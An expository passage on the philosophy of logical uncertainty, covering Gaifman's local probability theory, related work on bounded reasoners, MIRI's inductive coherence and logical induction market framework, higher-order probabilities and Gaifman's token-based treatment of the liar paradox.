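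### The cost of thinking

Gaifman uses an example with 1,000 stones to argue that the effort of computing is on a par with the effort of observing. Someone might object that the two kinds of ignorance differ, because a person who hasn't looked outside lacks a fact about the weather, whereas a person who has written down n already has everything needed to find out whether it is prime. We can make the comparison like this. Suppose we want to know the total weight of the stones. Weighing them all would take hours, and nobody would think us irrational for weighing twenty and multiplying the result by fifty. Now suppose that each stone's weight is painted on it and we have copied down all 1,000 figures. The total follows from these figures, but adding them also takes time. If we add the figures for the same twenty stones and multiply by fifty, we get the same estimate as before, with the same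 uncertainty. In both cases we can do the remaining work to be certain of the total, or settle for the estimate.

We could still discover a wrong estimate from the list by thought alone, but might need more weighing to discover one from the scales. This difference affects how we could correct the error, but not whether it was sensible to risk it.

Gaifman then concludes more broadly that all perspectives are local. Carnap had required people to base their probabilities on their total evidence. For a limited reasoner, it isn't clear what this includes, because the reasoner's evidence may settle a question through a derivation that nobody has carried out. The rule has to be revised to cover only what the reasoner is in a position to take into account.

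One of Gaifman's examples is a coin whose results follow a hidden algorithm. Someone who hasn't thought of the algorithm treats the results as random and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. The tosses so far may all fit the algorithm, so in a sense the evidence against 1/2 was there all along. But 1/2 was reasonable given the possibilities the person was considering. The person also couldn't have allowed for every such algorithm in advance, because the 1982 results imply that no computable prior gives them all positive probability. Mercier and colleagues note that Gaifman considers this trade-off between what a language can express and how complex a prior over it has to be an important and neglected problem in the philosophy of probability.

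Another example is finding an empty room on arriving for a seminar. People normally take it for granted that the seminar will meet, so when they find nobody there, they start to consider explanations that played no part in their earlier reasoning, such as a change of date. This enlarges the set of possibilities, whereas conditioning only redistributes probability among existing ones. On Gaifman's view, ordinary beliefs depend on a limited set of sentences just as much as beliefs about large primes do.

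### What the theory demands, and what it leaves open

Within S, the reasoner still has to be omniscient. If S contains a hundred sentences and forty of them form a proof, the rules require certainty about its last line, even if the reasoner has never noticed the proof. A computer can meet this requirement without much difficulty, at least in the weaker version of the theory. If each step of a proof uses at most two earlier lines, a program can find every sentence that has a local proof by repeatedly checking the pairs of sentences in S until it finds nothing new.

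Gaifman's theory only partly explains people's failures of deduction. In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew what each piece could do and had all the facts needed to explain the mate, but failed to put them together. Schwarz doubts that it helps to say that the player gave positive probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Gaifman's theory doesn't need such situations, because the mistake can be explained by a line of the derivation that was missing from S. But Schwarz points out that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. If all eight are in S, the failure counts as incoherence under the theory, which has no account of how people store and retrieve what they know.

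The theory also doesn't say which sentences should be in S. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds the same gap in any theory of limited reasoners. He argues that such reasoners can't give positive probability to every coherent hypothesis, because there are too many to track. They have to pick a "small world", a simplified model of their problem, and calculate within it. A poker player, for example, considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent is holding a card from another pack. Greco takes the term from Savage, who said in 1954 that he could not formulate criteria for choosing small worlds, and Greco doesn't offer any either. He suggests that open-mindedness means being ready to change the model when something unexpected happens, as people do when they find a seminar room unexpectedly empty.

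Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build such changes into the theory. They represent a person's state of mind with several probability assignments, each used in different choice situations. As the person's attention shifts, further batches of "obvious" logical information become available. This resembles a series of sets S, each coherent on its own terms, and it similarly leaves open what a person ought to attend to.

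Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, models more realistic reasoners by requiring their probabilities to be computable. This does not require choosing a set of sentences, but it limits the reasoner much less. A program with unlimited time can determine whether any given number is prime, so the computability requirement alone does not justify a reasoner's uncertainty about whether a number is prime.

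Gaifman's rules don't explain where the initial probabilities come from, either. They allowed 0.11 for "8,051 is prime" but would also have allowed 0.6, and 0.11 was better only because it matched the frequency of primes. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, develops the idea of matching frequencies into a general method. The best answer to a single question is the truth, so he evaluates procedures on a whole class of questions. Each procedure is penalized for how far its probabilities are from the truth, and the best is the one with the lowest average penalty among those that run within a fixed time. If the questions are whether random 434-digit numbers are prime, and there is no time to examine the numbers, the best procedure is to answer 1/1000 every time.

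The result depends on the class of questions, however. Mersenne's 2^67−1 belongs both to the 21-digit numbers and to the numbers one less than a power of 2 with a prime exponent, and primes aren't equally common in the two classes. MacFie accepts that the choice of class leaves room for subjectivity.

The last difficulty, which Savage had raised, is an infinite regress. To decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, a reasoner has to estimate its benefit, but making that estimate also takes effort. Deciding whether the estimate is worth making takes further thought, and so on. MacFie acknowledges the regress and avoids it by assuming that whoever compares the procedures has unlimited computing power.

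Gaifman's comparison of computing with observing provides a better reply. Someone deciding whether to weigh more stones could also ask whether working out the value of weighing them is worth the time. People end such questioning by habit or rough judgement, and we don't conclude that the weights of stones have no reasonable probabilities. If every perspective is local, all deliberation starts from some judgements that the reasoner hasn't deliberated about. This defends probabilities for arithmetic against the charge that they face a special regress, but it doesn't help a reasoner decide when to stop thinking.

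Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, offers a partial answer while developing Hacking's approach. Good had proved in 1967 that a person should never expect to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first. Pettigrew applies this theorem to logical learning to say when ignorance deserves criticism. Someone who skips easy reasoning when a lot is at stake is open to criticism, but someone who skips a long calculation when little is at stake may be rational. His example is a student checking a formula with a four-row truth table, who is reasonably unsure at first and grows more confident with each row. For a being with no limits on computation or memory, all reasoning is free, and Pettigrew holds that such a being should be logically omniscient. Levi's ideal therefore still holds, but only for such beings. Everyone else has to estimate the value of a calculation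 using the probabilities they already have.

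## MIRI's logical induction, and beliefs about one's own beliefs

In 2015 MIRI published *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and that building highly reliable artificial reasoners would require one.

Gaifman's 2004 paper is about the same problem, and people interested in MIRI's research recommended it to each other online as an introduction. But the two 2016 papers in which MIRI developed its own theory don't cite it. *Inductive Coherence* cites only one of Gaifman's papers, from 1964, and *Logical Induction* cites that one and his 1982 paper with Snir. The theories of his that they cite are therefore those about a reasoner with unlimited deduction. MIRI used them to describe the beliefs a limited reasoner should end up with, and looked for its own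 account of how the reasoner could reach them.

### Good probabilities before the proof

A program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit and still be useless along the way. For example, a program might assign probabilities to the digits of π at positions 3, 7, 61 and so on. The Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, gives these positions, and the fourth is so large that we couldn't even write out how many digits it has. The program might give probability 1 to both "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7" and "it is an 8", and correct both once it has computed the digit. Every sentence eventually gets the right value, so the limit is coherent. But no physical computer will ever reach the fourth position, and until then the program's answers are nonsense. The limit-computable probabilities that Mercier and colleagues constructed in 2026 have the same weakness.

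*Inductive Coherence* therefore adds conditions on the values along the way. They concern lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, which means that the time needed to reach the nth sentence grows only as a fixed power of n (polynomial time). The sentences about π form such a list, because writing down a claim about a digit is easy even when computing the digit is hopeless. The conditions are:

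- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n settles down to a limit.
- If we have three lists, and for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then their probabilities at stage n add up to a total that tends to 1.

The third condition has most of the important consequences. Applied to "the digit is a 7", "it is an 8" and "it is neither", it rules out being certain of both 7 and 8 for ever. We can also apply it to a list of theorems by grouping each theorem with two contradictions. Exactly one sentence in each group is true, and since the contradictions' probabilities tend to 0, the theorems' probabilities must tend to 1. This holds even if the shortest proofs grow so fast that the program is far from finding them.

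To show that a program can meet these conditions, the paper modifies an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012. The idea is to run randomly chosen programs, read their output as lists of sentences, and accept each list that is consistent with the axioms and the lists already accepted. If this continued forever, the accepted sentences would form a complete consistent extension of the axioms. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the extension, and Gaifman's 1964 theorem guarantees coherence. No program can check consistency perfectly, so the actual algorithm searches for contradictions up to a limit that rises at each stage.

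Inductive coherence still permits a probability of 0.91 that a distant digit is a 9 and 0.01 for each of the other nine digits, since these add up to 1. The paper acknowledges that its conditions don't ensure the more reasonable value of 0.1 for each digit, based on how often each seems to occur. Another MIRI paper of 2016 gave a method that could learn such frequencies, but it wasn't clear how to combine that method with inductive coherence.

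### Prices that no trader can beat

A few months later, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both properties from a single requirement on probabilities, which they treated as prices. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the sentence has probability 0.2, anyone can buy or sell the share for 20 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes new prices.

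A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. We value its holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such markings, its losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

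Suppose the price of "the digit at the nth position is a 7" stays at 20 cents as n grows. A trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover settles that digit, then sell a share in a later sentence, and repeat. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, a hundred sales bring in $20 and cost about $10 in payouts. The trader never has more than one unsettled bet and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the market. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price in a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents.

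The argument assumes that no quick method of choosing which digits to bet on, even one that uses the market's own prices, selects sevens at a rate other than one in ten. If one did, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to adjust.

Traders can also make money without any view about which sentences are true. Let C again be "PA is consistent", and suppose C costs 20 cents and not-C costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are together worth $10, although PA can never prove which ten pay. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader like this for each way the limiting prices could break the rules of coherence. They apply Gaifman's 1964 theorem to conclude that the limiting prices are a weighted mixture of complete consistent extensions. They credit Gaifman with first formalising coherence as the state a reasoner should approach, and describe their framework as a merger of his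 with Solomonoff's.

Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If a program quickly lists theorems with very long proofs, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however late its proof is found. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could start trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

The paper shows that unexploitable prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them. The algorithm goes through all possible traders, gives them limited budgets, and combines more and more of them into one big trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. When only one sentence is for sale, such a price exists because the amount the trader buys or sells changes continuously with the price, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at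 which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

### Giving up the Gaifman condition

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen requirements that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, and their algorithm meets the first twelve. The thirteenth, "Gaifman inductivity", requires a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalisation about numbers to become certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it to Gaifman's 1964 paper and count among its advocates Hutter and colleagues, whose 2012 paper opens with a quotation from Gaifman. Logical inductors don't meet this requirement, and their limiting prices don't satisfy the Gaifman condition either.

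To see why, suppose a trader with $1 spends 50 cents on C when the price is below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it is below 25 cents, and so on, getting at least one share each time. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. PA never refutes C, so some permitted marking would always make every share pay. The trader would then exploit the market, so the limiting price of C must be above 0. The same argument for not-C shows that the limiting price of C must be below $1, whereas the Gaifman condition requires it to be $1.

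For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of a finite version of C, "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA", tends to $1 as n increases. But the price of C itself converges to a value between $0 and $1.

In return, a logical inductor's limiting prices, which are limit-computable, give every consistent sentence a positive probability. The paper names Gaifman and Snir among those who demanded this property, called non-dogmatism, and they had proved in 1982 that no definable prior in their theory has it. The results don't conflict, because the 1982 theorem is about worlds that contain only the ordinary numbers, and the limiting prices also give weight to worlds with non-standard ones. Someone who thinks that arithmetic is about the ordinary numbers may reasonably dislike this exchange, but it lets us add any consistent sentence as a new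 axiom, condition on it, and still have a logical inductor.

### Exact today or approximate for ever

The markings that determine a trader's wealth on any given day resemble those in the stronger version of Gaifman's 2004 theory, but the requirements defined in terms of them differ between logical induction and Gaifman's theory.

| | Gaifman's 2004 theory | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences covered | A finite set S | Every sentence of the language |
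| Laws of probability | Exact, as far as local proofs reach | Exact only in the limit |
| Time | One moment | An endless sequence of days |
| "A distant digit of π is a 7" | Any value that the local proofs allow | Tends to 10% if the digits have no usable pattern |

The 2004 rules give someone who needs an answer today a guarantee that the logical induction criterion doesn't. If we set every price on day 23 to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profit from one bad day. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention that on day 17, "A and B" could cost 12 cents while B costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, so their definition caps such values at 100%. Gaifman's rules forbid such prices when a local proof links the sentences.

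However, those rules would let someone assign probability 0.91 to a 9 at each distant position and never improve. Traders can profit from that mistake, so a logical inductor can't make it indefinitely.

A serious problem is that no program can compute, for every sentence, how long the improvement will take. Suppose a program could compute a deadline after which a sentence's price would have to be above 99 cents if it were a theorem, and similar deadlines for prices still closer to $1. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but computability theory shows that this is impossible.

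Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. Their algorithm is extremely slow, and we can't direct it to focus on one question, so it doesn't solve Savage's problem of how to account for the effort of thinking. They hoped the theory would inspire usable methods, for example with a few simple traders in a limited domain, but they didn't test this.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer used parts of the theory of logical induction to address decisions. In their paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, an agent tests hypotheses that promise rewards and stops relying on those whose promised rewards don't materialise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction to mathematicians as one answer to a problem with FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate.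 The problem is that FairBot has to find a proof within its budget and can't use a statement that is merely probable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction alongside MIRI's earlier work on reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

### Probabilities of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* distinguishes between assigning probabilities to the sentences of an ordinary logical language and adding probability to the language itself, so that sentences can be about probabilities. Gaifman's 1964 paper takes the first approach. He turned to statements about probabilities in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, which he presented in 1986. Garrabrant and colleagues don't cite this work, but they prove a similar result about logical inductors.

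Gaifman's theory has two kinds of probability. One is a person's own, P, and the other belongs to a source that the person trusts, such as an expert or the person's better-informed future self. The central rule is

P(A, given that the trusted probability of A is x) = x.

For example, suppose we trust a forecaster who will announce tomorrow's probability of rain as either 0.9 or 0.2, and we think the two announcements equally likely. Our own probability of rain today should then be

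0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If the forecaster announces a probability of 0.9, we adopt 0.9 as our own. Gaifman also showed that a stronger version of the rule, which covers several trusted probabilities at once, requires the source to be certain of its own probabilities, except in cases with probability 0. For example, a forecaster who assigns rain a probability of 0.9 must be certain that 0.9 is the probability they assign.

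For a logical inductor, the trusted source is the same market on a later day. If a sentence is equally likely to be priced at 90 or 20 cents next month, its price today should be about 55 cents. If today's price were 40 cents, a trader could buy now and sell next month at an average profit of 15 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's prices come to match the expected later prices for any list of sentences that can be generated quickly. They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, the probability the market assigns to A today, given that A's later price will be above 95 cents, is at least 0.95. Gaifman's person already knows all the consequences of what they accept and is waiting for news about the world, whereas the later market may differ just because it has had more time to compute.

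Gaifman's exact rule fails, however, for some sentences about the market itself. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that is equivalent to "on day 100, the price of L will be below 50 cents". If this price is exactly 50 cents, L is false, so the probability of L conditional on that price should be 0, but the rule would make it 0.5.

No event like L can exist in Gaifman's theory. A source that is certain of its own probabilities would be certain whether its probability for L was below 0.5, and so whether L was true. It would therefore have to give L probability 1 or 0. Either leads to a contradiction, because probability 1 would make it certain that L was false, and probability 0 would make it certain that L was true. Arithmetic can't exclude L in this way, so Garrabrant and colleagues make the condition approximate. When the later price is only known to be very close to 50 cents, the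 probability of L is about 0.5, and it falls to nearly 0 only when we specify exactly 50 cents.

"Logical Induction" uses the same idea for sentences about their own current price. For each n, let X(n) be a sentence equivalent to "on day n, the price of X(n) is below 80 cents". If the price is clearly below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders buy. If it is clearly above, the sentence is false and they sell. The price of X(n) on day n therefore tends to 80 cents as n grows, and is so close to it that traders can't tell which side it will fall on.

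### Two copies of the liar

Gaifman studied self-reference directly in *Pointers to Truth* (1992), which is about truth and not probability. Consider these two lines:

Line 1: The sentence on line 1 is not true.
Line 2: The sentence on line 1 is not true.

If line 1 is true, then what it says is the case, so it isn't true. If it is false, then it isn't true, which is what it says, so it is true. Most people would conclude that something has gone wrong with line 1 and that it isn't true, which is line 2 word for word. If the same words always have the same truth value, stating that conclusion brings the paradox back.

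Gaifman solves this by giving truth values to tokens, the particular occurrences of a sentence. To evaluate line 1, we first have to evaluate line 1 itself. His procedure detects this loop and marks the token as a gap, neither true nor false. To evaluate line 2, we also look at line 1 and find a gap. A gap isn't true, so line 2 is true. The two tokens have the same words and refer to the same thing, but only the first depends on itself.

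This works because line 2 is outside the loop. By contrast, "No token of this sentence is true" applies to all its own tokens, so repeating it to report that an earlier token failed creates another token in the same loop.

A logical inductor doesn't need truth-value gaps. The price of X(n) on day n is a definite number that a program can compute, so X(n) is either true or false. Once day n has passed, the theorem prover can calculate that price, and the price of X(n) then moves from about 80 cents to $1 or to nothing. As with Gaifman's second line, the sentence is evaluated from outside the self-reference, in this case on a later day. But Gaifman's two tokens can differ in truth value at the same time, while a logical inductor gives a sentence only one price on any given day.
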